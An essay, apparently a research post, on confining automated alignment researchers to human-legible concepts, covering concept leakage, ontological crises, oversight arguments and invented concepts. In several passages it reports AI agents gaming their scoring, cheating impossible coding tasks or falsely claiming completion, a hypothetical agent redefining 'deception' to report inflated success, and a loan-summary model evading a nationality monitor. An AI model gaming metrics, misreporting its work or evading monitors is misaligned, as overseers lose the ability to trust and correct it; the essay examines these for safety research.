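On x-rays, the bottleneck doesn't hurt performance, because radiologists use those ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list contained nearly everything the model needed. On birds, the standard network performs better than every bottleneck model, though the joint version closes most of the gap. Alignment research isn't much like either task, because nobody can list concepts in advance and know that the list is enough.

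The multitask network names human concepts correctly and identifies birds more accurately than the other models, but it has another path from the photograph to the answer, so correcting one of its concepts doesn't change its answer. An AAR's report could similarly mislead readers if it puts a conventional explanation next to a result the AAR found in some other way.

### Concept leakage

The joint model does better on birds because training can adjust its concepts to suit the task, so a concept can carry more information than its name suggests. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that this happens even when the concepts are useless for the task and the network learns them without access to the task. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones, using images of handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed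 and only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither concept was true of any image, so the model should have scored 50%, the same as guessing, but it scored 69%.

The extra information came from the model expressing each concept as a probability instead of a plain yes or no. Among images that aren't a 4, one that looks a little like a 4 gets a higher value than one that looks nothing like it. These small differences reveal a good deal about which digit the image shows. Researchers call this concept leakage, where a value with a familiar label is roughly right but also carries information that the label doesn't describe.

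A second experiment shows how leakage can hide a missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and trained a bottleneck model to tell whether at least two were positive. The model had only two concepts, "the first is positive" and "the second is positive". If both are positive the answer is yes, if neither is it is no, and otherwise it depends on the third number, for which the model has no concept. They measured success as the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. If the concepts carried only yes-or-no values, the best possible score would be 0.875, because a quarter of such pairs would be ties that could only be broken at random. The model scored 0.999 because training had put information about the third number into the concepts for the first two.

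Someone reading this model's concepts would have concluded that two human ideas were enough for nearly perfect predictions. The same could happen if a developer required an AAR to justify every decision with scores on ten approved concepts. The second decimal of a "sycophancy" score could carry information unrelated to sycophancy, even if the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that, in general, the more a model leaks, the less its human overseers can follow its reasoning.

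Allowing only a yes or no for each concept would remove the intermediate values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this brought accuracy back to about 50% on artificial data whose concepts had no bearing on the answer. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture more about the data than one would expect. The two results are compatible because leakage through yes-or-no concepts depends on how many there are. Two answers can distinguish four cases and twenty can distinguish more than a million, so a list of concepts long enough for research would leave plenty of room for leakage.

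Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding a spare, unlabelled concept to the bottleneck, hoping it would absorb the missing information. It did not do so reliably, and the named concepts still leaked.

### Language models with a concept layer

Most of this early work concerned images and small tables of data. *From Found to Designed* (2026), a position paper, says that researchers have only recently begun to build explicit concepts into the core of language models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards useful information that the chosen concepts miss. Some designs therefore add a side channel to carry that information. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes a way to insert concept layers into an existing language model, and reports that the altered model performs about as well as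 the original and that their outputs mostly match.

The most ambitious example is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and then trained the model with these labels. Just before the model chooses a word, a concept module splits its internal state h into three parts:

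h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of known concepts from the library, u is a weighted sum of many more unknown concepts that the model forms by itself, and ε is the remainder. The last step of the model is linear, so the score of each possible next word splits into the same three parts. If a word scores 5.0, for example, 3.0 might come from known concepts, 1.5 from unknown ones and 0.5 from the remainder.

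Guide Labs reports that its Steerling-8B model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also report that the concept module's overhead stays small and fixed as models grow. These results, if other groups confirm them, would weaken the common belief that interpretable models must keep falling further behind.

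Steerling-8B is not a confined model, however, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand all of it. Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original state, so the module labels information without blocking any. Strict confinement would mean deleting u and ε and accepting any resulting loss. The module also sits at the end of the network, and the layers before it can use any concepts in their computations.

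Leakage also remains possible. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that contains hidden information about gender. They penalise correlation between known and unknown concepts to keep the two separate. But Mahinpei and colleagues found, in a different kind of model, that uncorrelated concepts can still carry information about each other.

### Two designs with confinement built in

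Two proposals would make human understanding part of an AI system's design. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a system with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In some versions, people can audit the world model, so they must be able to read and question every concept in it.

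This approach would confine the goals and the written model to concepts humans understand, but not the reasoning of the AI that proposes actions. A developer could verify compliance by having experts read the model and a computer check the proof. The usual criticism is that a proof covers only what the model includes. If the model omits the possibility that an AI might persuade its operators to switch off a safeguard, the system can be unsafe even when the proof is correct. An AAR would also need a readable mathematical account of how training changes an AI model's honesty, and finding one is an unsolved problem in alignment. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims at narrower uses such as managing electricity grids.

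In 2023 the London company Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation, which means building AI systems that reason in human-like steps, with human-like strengths and failings, and leaving as little of the work as possible to opaque models. A person could follow the reasoning of such an AAR from one step to the next, so the AAR would be confined in its working notes as well as its reports. Critics found the proposal too vague to assess and doubted that such systems could compete with ordinary ones. If a language model carries out each step, the work within the steps may also be unlike human reasoning, even when the sequence looks human. Conjecture published the proposal as a sketch, without a working system that could settle these doubts.

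### Where a developer could check compliance

Compliance is easiest to check for the metrics a developer uses to judge success. The developer can keep the scoring program out of the agents' hands, as in the April study, and require people to approve any new one before an agent uses it. These controls don't cover the measures an agent invents while working, such as Overlap Density, a score that an agent created to raise another score.

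A developer can check a report by giving the four tests from the previous section to people like those who will review the work. The report complies if those people pass. This does not show that the AAR reached its conclusion by the reasoning in the report, and no training method described here guarantees that it did.

An agent's working notes allow only a partial check. People or monitoring models can search the notes for undefined terms, such as "type K", and ask the agent to explain them. Wen and colleagues kept important logs outside the agents' sandboxes so that the agents could not delete them by accident, which also lets people inspect the logs later. The developer should not use the results of these inspections as a training reward, because the agent might learn to keep unfamiliar ideas out of its notes while still using them.

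No current method can verify that an AAR's internal representations contain only human concepts. A concept bottleneck comes closest, but its concepts can carry information that their labels don't describe, and someone who reads only the labels can't detect this. A developer can therefore enforce confinement only on an agent's reports and official metrics, and to some extent on its notes.

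## The safety case for confinement

A rule that a developer can enforce only on reports and official metrics may still be worth having, because people rely on these to decide whether a new AI system is safe. The first argument for such a rule is that people cannot find the errors in a safety assessment if they don't understand its concepts. The second is that an AAR that swaps its concepts for better ones may stop working towards what people asked for.

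### The oversight argument

The oversight argument has four premises:

1. People must judge the safety assessment of a new AI system before a developer deploys the system.
2. They can judge the assessment only if they understand the concepts it relies on.
3. They will miss errors in the parts they do not understand.
4. In alignment research, a missed error may come to light only after the developer has deployed a dangerous system.

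The conclusion is that AARs should use only human-legible concepts, at least in any work that a safety assessment relies on.

Bowkis and colleagues provide most of the support for these premises, although they do not propose confinement. They want researchers to find training methods that make agents reliable at fuzzy tasks. They worry that a safety assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it.

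Under one plan, people and existing agents together estimate the probability that each new agent is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the probability is low enough, the developer deploys the agent, which then helps to assess its successor. One bad assessment can therefore make all the later ones unreliable. If each assessment has an independent 3% chance of approving a scheming agent, the chance that at least one gets through over ten generations is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

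### Who judges, and what they need to understand

If another AI system did the judging, as one might propose against the first premise, someone would still have to decide whether to trust it, and that would take another safety assessment. Adding a third system to vet the judge would only postpone the decision. An AI judge might understand concepts that people lack, and it could read far more, but one from the same family as the agents it reviews might also share their mistakes. Anthropic concluded from the April study that people need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

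Chen and colleagues consider their own task comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. But people had to choose the benchmarks. Before accepting one, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses, partly to check that the test brought out the behaviour itself and that the model had not simply misunderstood it. Nobody could make these checks for a behaviour they could not recognise. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring.

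The second premise is false for some kinds of work. People can check a computer-verified proof without understanding it, and the main alternative to confinement relies on this. A safety assessment is different because much of it consists of judgements about what the evidence means. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an experiment on a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a flaw so that they can study it. To decide how much the experiment reveals about whether the next agent is scheming, a reviewer has to judge whether the trained flaw resembles one that might arise by itself. If an AAR says the two are alike because they share a property no person can recognise, the reviewer can't tell whether that similarity matters.

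Debate might reduce what the reviewer has to understand. Two AI systems argue about a claim, and the reviewer settles a single step on which they disagree. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that alien concepts might matter less for methods like debate than for those that inspect a model's internal states, though they would still make the job harder. Debate could help a good deal if the disputed step is always in familiar terms, but nothing guarantees this. Bowkis and colleagues add that some steps will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, and that existing methods have no good way to combine many uncertain answers that depend on one another.

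### Why reviewers would miss errors

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find it harder to spot errors in AARs' research than in human research. Confinement would help with some of these problems much more than others.

Confinement would help most with arguments that people cannot evaluate. These might rely on concepts foreign to humans, or on rules of thumb that an agent has learned from more data than any person could read. Bowkis and colleagues expect safety assessments to contain more of these arguments as agents write more of the assessments and human researchers come to resemble a funding body reviewing the results of its grants. Even if the agent explains an unfamiliar concept, reviewers depend on that explanation, and *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* warns that a system could easily mislead people when giving one. Under confinement, reviewers would reject an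 assessment that relied on such a concept without having to work out whether the assessment was correct.

Agents may also make mistakes that a human would not. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test from something that no reviewer would think to check. Bowkis and colleagues call these "alien mistakes", but they don't have to involve alien concepts. Anyone can understand the problem with the file name once somebody points it out, so a confined AAR could still make that mistake.

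Training can make an agent's errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. Five obvious errors and 40 subtle ones survive, so 89% of the remaining errors are subtle. If the developer then trains the agent on the reviewers' approval, the agent learns to avoid the errors they catch, and the share of subtle errors grows. Confinement would prevent errors that reviewers miss because they lack the relevant concepts, but it would do nothing about a subtle statistical mistake in plain English, and the plain English might make reviewers less suspicious.

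Correlated evidence is a problem even when every paper is legible. Agents that share their training may share their mistakes, and they may all rely on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. Some numbers show how much a common assumption could matter. Say that reviewers start with a 50% probability of scheming, and that each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one theory of how agents behave, and that after reading them the reviewers should still give this theory a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers are worthless and the probability is still 50%. The overall probability is then

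0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

which is about fifty times higher. The reviewers may understand every word and still arrive at 0.1%. Confinement offers only indirect help here, because an assumption stated in familiar terms is easier to recognise in the next paper that relies on it.

The last of the five reasons is the amount of research. Ten papers contain 45 pairs that might depend on each other, and a thousand papers contain 499,500. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. Reviewers with so much to read will also hurry. A developer could ask an agent to select the few papers that matter most, but then the reviewers would have to trust its selection. A confinement rule might reduce the volume somewhat by excluding work that AARs cannot put in familiar terms, but probably not enough to matter.

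### Errors in familiar terms

Many errors don't involve unfamiliar concepts. The AARs in both Anthropic studies gamed their scoring in ways that people understood once they saw them. Bowkis and colleagues report similar behaviour in other settings. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples.

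These cases show that legible work can be dishonest or wrong, but they don't refute the third premise, which concerns work that people do not understand. If anything, they support it, because researchers could recognise the tricks and disqualify the entries. The researchers might have accepted the same high scores if they had been unable to tell a trick from a discovery.

A harder objection is that people often judge familiar concepts badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it despite a lack of evidence. They would have passed all four tests for understanding the concept without learning that the aether did not exist.

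But the physicists' understanding helped them discover the mistake. They could work out that if the earth moves through an aether, the measured speed of light should depend on its direction. Michelson and Morley looked for this effect in 1887 and did not find it, and Einstein's special theory of relativity made the aether unnecessary in 1905. Someone who merely accepted predictions from a machine that used the concept would not have known what experiment to try. So legibility lets people find an error, though it may take them decades.

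Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of alignment research because it looks to him like normal science, which he thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating. He is less confident about conceptual research, where people can't run experiments and can only think about the question. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress. If he is right, the third premise threatens some parts of a safety assessment more than others. An unfamiliar concept in a training method may do little harm if experiments keep showing that the method works. Going from those experiments to a claim about a system that hasn't been deployed is closer to conceptual research, where people can check a claim only by thinking it through, and an unfamiliar concept prevents them from doing that.

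### Finding out too late

Most sciences can tolerate errors because later work corrects them. Bowkis and colleagues observe that this correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on it, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes some tasks as "unsafe to verify" and suggests that alignment research may lack tasks whose outcomes provide reasonably safe feedback. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that developers can eventually measure capabilities by something as crude as revenue and can try again after a failure, whereas for alignment they have only fallible human judgement and a failure may be permanent.

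Weaker systems seem to have given some warning of misalignment so far, and a developer could answer that gradual deployment will continue to provide it. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misaligned behaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something plainly deceptive. But a scheming agent hides its objective and might behave well throughout a limited release. Methods that people have tested only on systems weaker than themselves may also stop working on stronger ones. The fourth premise is only that a missed error *may* come to light too late, and because the harm could be catastrophic, a modest probability is enough for the argument.

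The premise limits the argument for confinement, which is strongest for claims that a developer cannot test without taking the risk it wants to rule out. Most of these claims will be in the safety assessment itself. Confinement would add little safety where the developer can try a method and withdraw it if it causes trouble, as it could if an AAR found a strange method for making a chatbot less sycophantic.

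The case for confinement is also strong for metrics, because a flaw in a metric affects every method that agents later optimise against it, whereas a flaw in a training method affects only that method. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to find it harder to spot flaws in metrics that agents propose than in human-designed ones such as the PGR. Anthropic sees evaluation design as the emerging bottleneck in alignment research, so developers will be tempted to hand this work to agents too.

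### Ontological crises

The second argument for confinement starts from a general problem with artificial agents. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a programmer who gives an agent a goal defined in terms of the agent's model of the world. If the agent later adopts a better model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the change of concepts that causes it is an ontology shift.

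He gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent starts with classical physics, in which temperature depends on the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The new model is more accurate, but the agent's goal doesn't specify which states in that model to pursue.

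De Blanc's remedy is to translate the goal. Let U_old be the value the agent gives to each state in its old model. For every state s in the new model, the agent works out which old states it corresponds to and how strongly, and takes the average:

U_new(s) = sum over old states t of (probability that s corresponds to t) × U_old(t)

To find these probabilities, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. For example, if the agent predicts the result of a step to the right in the new model, it should get about the same answer as if it translated its position into the old model, predicted the step there and translated the result back. The two models should also predict about the same observations. De Blanc had a program adjust both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it could.

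De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the last one on the right. Then it discovers there are five. The table shows the best map the program found in ten runs, slightly rounded, and the resulting values for two goals. De Blanc considered only the goal of standing at the right end. The other goal, standing in the second cell from the left, shows what can go wrong.

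| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end carries over to the new model because both models have one and the agent can see it. The second cell is harder to translate. The new middle cell has no counterpart in the old model, so the translation gives the agent half credit for standing there, which the programmer never decided. She may have chosen the second cell because it is next to the left wall, in which case the middle cell should be worth nothing. Or she may have wanted the agent just left of centre, which could mean either cell in a five-cell corridor. The agent can't calculate the answer because the old goal doesn't contain it.

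De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, so his paper is better evidence that the problem exists than that anyone can solve it. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent observes, such as a reward signal, because observations keep their meaning when the model changes. He rejects this because people care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. An AAR that pursues a benchmark score is in a similar position, because its goal stays clear but is not quite the one people had in mind.

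The argument for confinement is that an AAR should not change the concepts in which people have stated its goals. De Blanc points out that a programmer who assigns values to states by hand has to understand the model that contains them, and that perhaps nobody will understand a model the agent has learned for itself. If the goal stays in terms people understand, they can at least tell what they have asked for. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives an extreme example of a system changing its concepts, in which a developer gets the system to accept correction from humans and it then stops believing that humans exist.

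An obvious drawback of confinement is that an agent that cannot change its concepts cannot learn very much. De Blanc makes this point about agents with a fixed ontology, and *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility that locking an ontology would seriously limit learning. But a developer doesn't have to fix the whole ontology. It can require that people state and measure the goal in concepts they understand, and let the AAR use any concepts to model the rest of the world. Whether the human concept will still have a counterpart in the AAR's new ontology is an open question, which the natural abstraction hypothesis is partly an attempt to answer.

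De Blanc adds that humans face ontological crises too. This weakens the argument a little, since human goals would not stay fixed even without AI. But when people discover that an old concept no longer fits, they can decide for themselves what they care about, whereas an AAR that makes the same discovery may make that decision for them without telling them.

### An agent that redefines deception

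Suppose a developer tells an AAR to reduce deception in a chatbot and gives it 1,000 transcripts, of which human judges have marked 100 as deceptive. The AAR examines the chatbot's internal states and finds a signal, which it calls D. D predicts better than the judges' labels whether the chatbot will make a false statement later in the conversation. D also flags 100 transcripts, 90 of which the judges marked as deceptive, so D and the judges each pick out ten transcripts that the other does not.

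In the ten cases that only the judges marked, the chatbot misleads people without stating anything false. For example, a customer asks whether a heater has caused any fires, and the chatbot replies truthfully that the heater passed every official safety test. The chatbot knows of 40 complaints but doesn't mention them. Some of the ten cases that only D marked are harmless, such as a villain's lies in a story that the user requested. In others, the chatbot has been honest so far but lies three turns later, and D is arguably more useful than the judges in those cases.

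The AAR now replaces "deception" with D, because D predicts better, and trains the chatbot until no transcript fits D. At best, this removes the 90 cases that fit D and that the judges called deceptive, and leaves the ten misleading but true answers. But the training may teach the chatbot to mislead people with true answers, which D does not cover. If this happens in a third of the 90 cases, 40 deceptive transcripts remain. The AAR reports that deception has fallen by 100%, while the judges would have put the fall at 60%.

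The AAR has not lied, and its concept predicts better than the human one. But people wanted the chatbot to stop misleading its users, not a prediction of false statements, and the heater case is clearly misleading. Like the middle cell in the corridor, the 20 disputed transcripts raise a question about what people want that D's accuracy can't settle.

Confinement would prevent the substitution where it does the most damage. The AAR could not make D the official metric or call it "deception" in a report until people had learned what it measures. It would have to report the judges' figure, and somebody who saw that 40 cases remained would read them. The AAR could still use D privately to choose among training methods, but its choices would have to pass a test that people understand.

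### Where the human concept fails

People can lose part of a concept even without an AAR. In the August study, Chen and colleagues asked their agents to reduce deception, which they defined as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. In the test, the model first answers a neutral question, saying for example that the capital of Australia is Canberra. A user then offers it a $200 tip to say what he wants to hear, and the test is whether it changes its answer. The winning agent called its method "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing". Despite the name, the core idea is easy to follow and close to that of the best human proposal. The model is trained on its own honest answers so that it gives the same answer with or without the pressure.

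Humans can understand the definition, so a confinement rule would allow it. But it doesn't cover the heater case, because the chatbot's answer there is true. Chen and colleagues also treat following an instruction to lie as a separate problem with a different mechanism. They state their definition openly, but a reviewer who sees only that "deception" has fallen could make the same mistake as a reader of the report on D.

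The word "deception" is also unclear in cases that people never had to consider before. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, examine what it would take to test a tool that detects strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To test the tool, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that none exist yet.

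One difficulty is telling whether a model is deceiving strategically or by reflex. A stick insect deceives birds with the shape of its body and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs based on what she thinks her opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the final decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or just picked up a habit of writing harshly about those applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

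Researchers can investigate such cases by varying what a model has reason to believe and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Applying this test to a model requires knowing what the model believes, which is itself difficult.

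Role-play also makes deception hard to identify. Models used to be reluctant to deceive, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios that encouraged it. It is unclear whether a model in such a scenario intends to deceive anyone or is just playing the part. A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe, so a model that contradicts an earlier answer may be honest both times. These problems may affect the August study, because its deception benchmarks come from a test called MASK. Smith and colleagues use an example from another part of MASK to show how hard it is to tell deception from role-play.

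A confined AAR would have to decide whether the loan model counts as deceptive. It could defend either answer in familiar words, and it might choose the one that gives it a better score. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring the AAR to report cases where reasonable readings of a concept give different answers, and by having people decide those cases before the AAR continues. Smith and colleagues also consider measuring whether a model states what it believes to be false, regardless of its intentions. They think this could help but would run into mostly similar problems. The loan model could pass such a test because a summary can be harsh without containing a false statement. Researchers may need finer distinctions than "deception" provides to classify the model well, and a strict confinement rule would forbid an AAR from proposing them.

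## What is lost when AI researchers may not invent concepts

A rule that stops an automated alignment researcher (AAR) from drawing finer distinctions than "deception" might also stop it from finding an idea that alignment research needs. In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022), Leike wrote that with an AAR, developers don't need to restrict their search to techniques humans could devise.

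Leike's remark assumes that developers already have a formal theory of what it means for an AI system to be aligned with a person. He was sketching a permanent solution to alignment, which would begin with a theory precise enough for a theorem prover to check any claim made in its terms. A program could then search for training methods that satisfy the theory's definition of alignment, and it wouldn't matter whether a person could have thought of them. But Leike writes that nobody has anything like this theory and that he isn't sure how to approach it. Among other things, it would have to cover tasks that the person can't understand, and settle or avoid the question of which parts of a complex system make up an agent. So his remark doesn't justify an unrestricted search today, and humans may well need new concepts to write the theory down.

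The capability argument against confinement has three premises:

1. Making very capable AI systems safe requires ideas that humans do not have.
2. Some of these ideas require new concepts.
3. A confined AAR cannot reach them in time.

If all three premises are true, confinement could leave developers without a solution when they need one. Logic and computer science give the third good support, at least for some kinds of problem. Alignment researchers disagree about the other two.

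### Why removable definitions still matter

In principle, many new concepts are unnecessary. If a mathematician defines a new word as shorthand for a phrase in old words, anyone can replace the word with the phrase wherever it occurs. Any theorem in the old vocabulary that she proves with the new word therefore also has a proof without it. If all of an AAR's concepts were like this, a confined AAR could reach every conclusion in familiar terms that an unconfined one could.

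The trouble is the length of the replacement. Let S(x) be the number after x, and define

D₀(x) = S(x), Dₖ₊₁(x) = Dₖ(Dₖ(x)).

D₁ applies S twice, D₂ applies it four times, and Dₖ applies it 2ᵏ times. The definitions up to D₃₀ take 31 short lines, but D₃₀ applies S 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 times. Written out using only S, at three characters per application and 3,000 characters per page, D₃₀(0) would fill more than a million pages.

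Proofs grow in the same way. Suppose the only rules are that 0 is a number and that S(x) is a number whenever x is. With the definitions, we can prove that D₃₀(0) is a number in about 30 steps, because if Dₖ always turns numbers into numbers, then so does Dₖ₊₁, which applies Dₖ twice. Without them, we have to apply the rule about S more than a billion times. Writing the number as 2³⁰ would also rely on a defined concept, exponentiation.

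### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos found a far more extreme case in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It concerns a function f that grows extraordinarily fast. Read as statements about whole numbers, its rules are

f(x, 1) = 2
f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y)).

When x is 1, the function f(x, y) doubles y. When x is 2, it gives powers of two, and when x is 3, it gives towers of twos, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. Boolos adds two premises, that 1 has some property d and that n + 1 has d whenever n does. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has d.

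This is obviously true, since one can start at 1 and keep adding 1. But first-order logic, which allows statements about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers, offers no practical way to prove it without lemmas. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports Boolos's result that a proof without lemmas would need a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5), far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

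The proof is short in second-order logic, which allows statements about properties. A property is inductive if 1 has it and x + 1 has it whenever x does. Let p(x, y) mean that f(x, y) has every inductive property. One can show that if p holds for every y in row x of the function's table, it also holds for every y in the next row. Four steps lead from row 1 to row 5, so f(5, 5) has every inductive property, including d.

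Benzmüller and colleagues tried the problem on automated theorem provers for higher-order logic, with a limit of 300 seconds, and the provers couldn't solve it without help. When the researchers supplied the definitions of "inductive" and p, three provers found a short proof, the fastest in 13.8 seconds. When they combined the two definitions into one, the same prover needed 0.2 seconds. Boolos had worked out the lemmas by hand, but the provers found them unaided once they had the definitions. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) also describes provers finishing in milliseconds after a person supplies the definition.

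The definition of "inductive" refers to all properties, so it is more than an abbreviation for something in the original language. A confinement rule that allowed abbreviations but no richer means of expression would therefore rule out the short proof. But mathematicians have known about inductive properties since the nineteenth century, so a confined AAR could use them. The example shows that one missing concept can make a solvable problem hopeless in practice, but it gives no reason to think that alignment contains such a problem.

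### Hempel's dilemma

Many scientific concepts have no exact definition in older terms. The philosopher Carl Hempel asked in "The Theoretician's Dilemma" (1958) why scientists need terms for things they can't observe directly. If such a term doesn't help to connect observations, it is useless. If it does, scientists could state the connections directly and drop the term. Either way, they seem able to do without it.

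A developer could defend confinement in the same way. If an AAR uses a strange concept to discover that some training method makes a model more honest, it can report that finding and leave out the concept.

Hempel answered that scientists also use theoretical terms to draw uncertain conclusions from incomplete evidence. His example was white phosphorus, which smells like garlic, dissolves in turpentine and burns the skin. A chemist who observes some of these signs infers that the substance is probably white phosphorus, and then predicts that it will catch fire at about 30°C, even though no law connects the smell of garlic with fire.

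Replacing the concept with direct rules from signs to predictions would take a lot of rules. Say that a substance has five signs and ten known effects. With the concept, a chemist needs 15 links, one for each sign and each effect. Without it, the chemist may need a separate rule for each of the 31 combinations of signs and each of the ten effects, or 310 rules. Discovering an eleventh effect could then mean adding 31 more rules instead of one link.

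Alignment researchers use "scheming" in much the same way. They infer it from scattered signs, then use it to predict what the model will do in untested situations. If an AAR found a better concept for this purpose, a report that left it out would lose most of its predictions about new cases, and safety assessments depend on those predictions.

### Programs that extend their own language

Experiments in program synthesis give an idea of how useful invented concepts are. In this field, a system has to write a program from a few examples of what the program should do. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong et al., 2021) describes a system that extends its own programming language as it learns. It first searches for programs that solve its training problems. It then rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms, looks for pieces that recur, and adds those that make the solutions shorter overall to its library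 of functions. Finally, it trains a neural network, partly on problems it has made up, to guess which library functions a new problem needs.

On problems about lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find the largest element, and then to find the *n*th largest. With this last function, it could sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written without the learned functions, the same program has 32 calls, and a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

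Search effort grows roughly as the number of options at each step raised to the power of the number of steps. With ten functions to choose from, there are 10³² possible programs of 32 calls. If the library grows to 30 functions but the program shrinks to five calls, there are only 30⁵, or about 24 million. The extra functions add options at every step, but the neural network is meant to rule out the unlikely ones.

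Brute force is a weak baseline, so the more informative comparisons in *DreamCoder* (2020), a preprint by Ellis, Wong and colleagues, are those that removed one part of the system. The full system solved nearly 100% of new problems in drawing pictures and building towers of blocks. It never solved more than 60% without library learning, or with library learning but no neural network, so the new concepts helped only when the system also had a neural network to guide their use. Training also raised the share of text-editing problems solved within ten minutes from 3.7% to 79.6%, which is the combined effect of both parts.

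DreamCoder's new functions also made its programs easier to read. A programmer can see at a glance that the five-call program takes the largest number, then the next largest. The 32-call version uses only the functions the researchers had supplied at the start, and Ellis and colleagues call it "long and cryptic". A confinement rule that banned new terms from an AAR's reports could likewise make them harder to understand, even though every word was familiar.

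Most of the concepts DreamCoder invented were ones programmers already had, such as a function that applies the same operation to every element of a list. A few were odder, such as a routine for drawing S-shaped curves, which Ellis and colleagues thought might be less interpretable. DreamCoder could check its programs automatically, and its easy training problems required the same concepts as the hard ones. Ellis and colleagues warn that the method wouldn't work if the easy problems were about lists and the hard ones about networks. Alignment research may well face a similar mismatch, because researchers can practise on problems involving today's models, but the hard problems involve much more capable systems.

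### Systems that form mathematical concepts

Mathematics offers examples closer to the kind of invention the capability argument is about. Programs have formed mathematical concepts since Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician of 1976. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), the program used hand-written rules to rate each concept, for instance by its number of examples or its links to other highly rated concepts, and then chose what to explore next. Recent systems try to learn such ratings.

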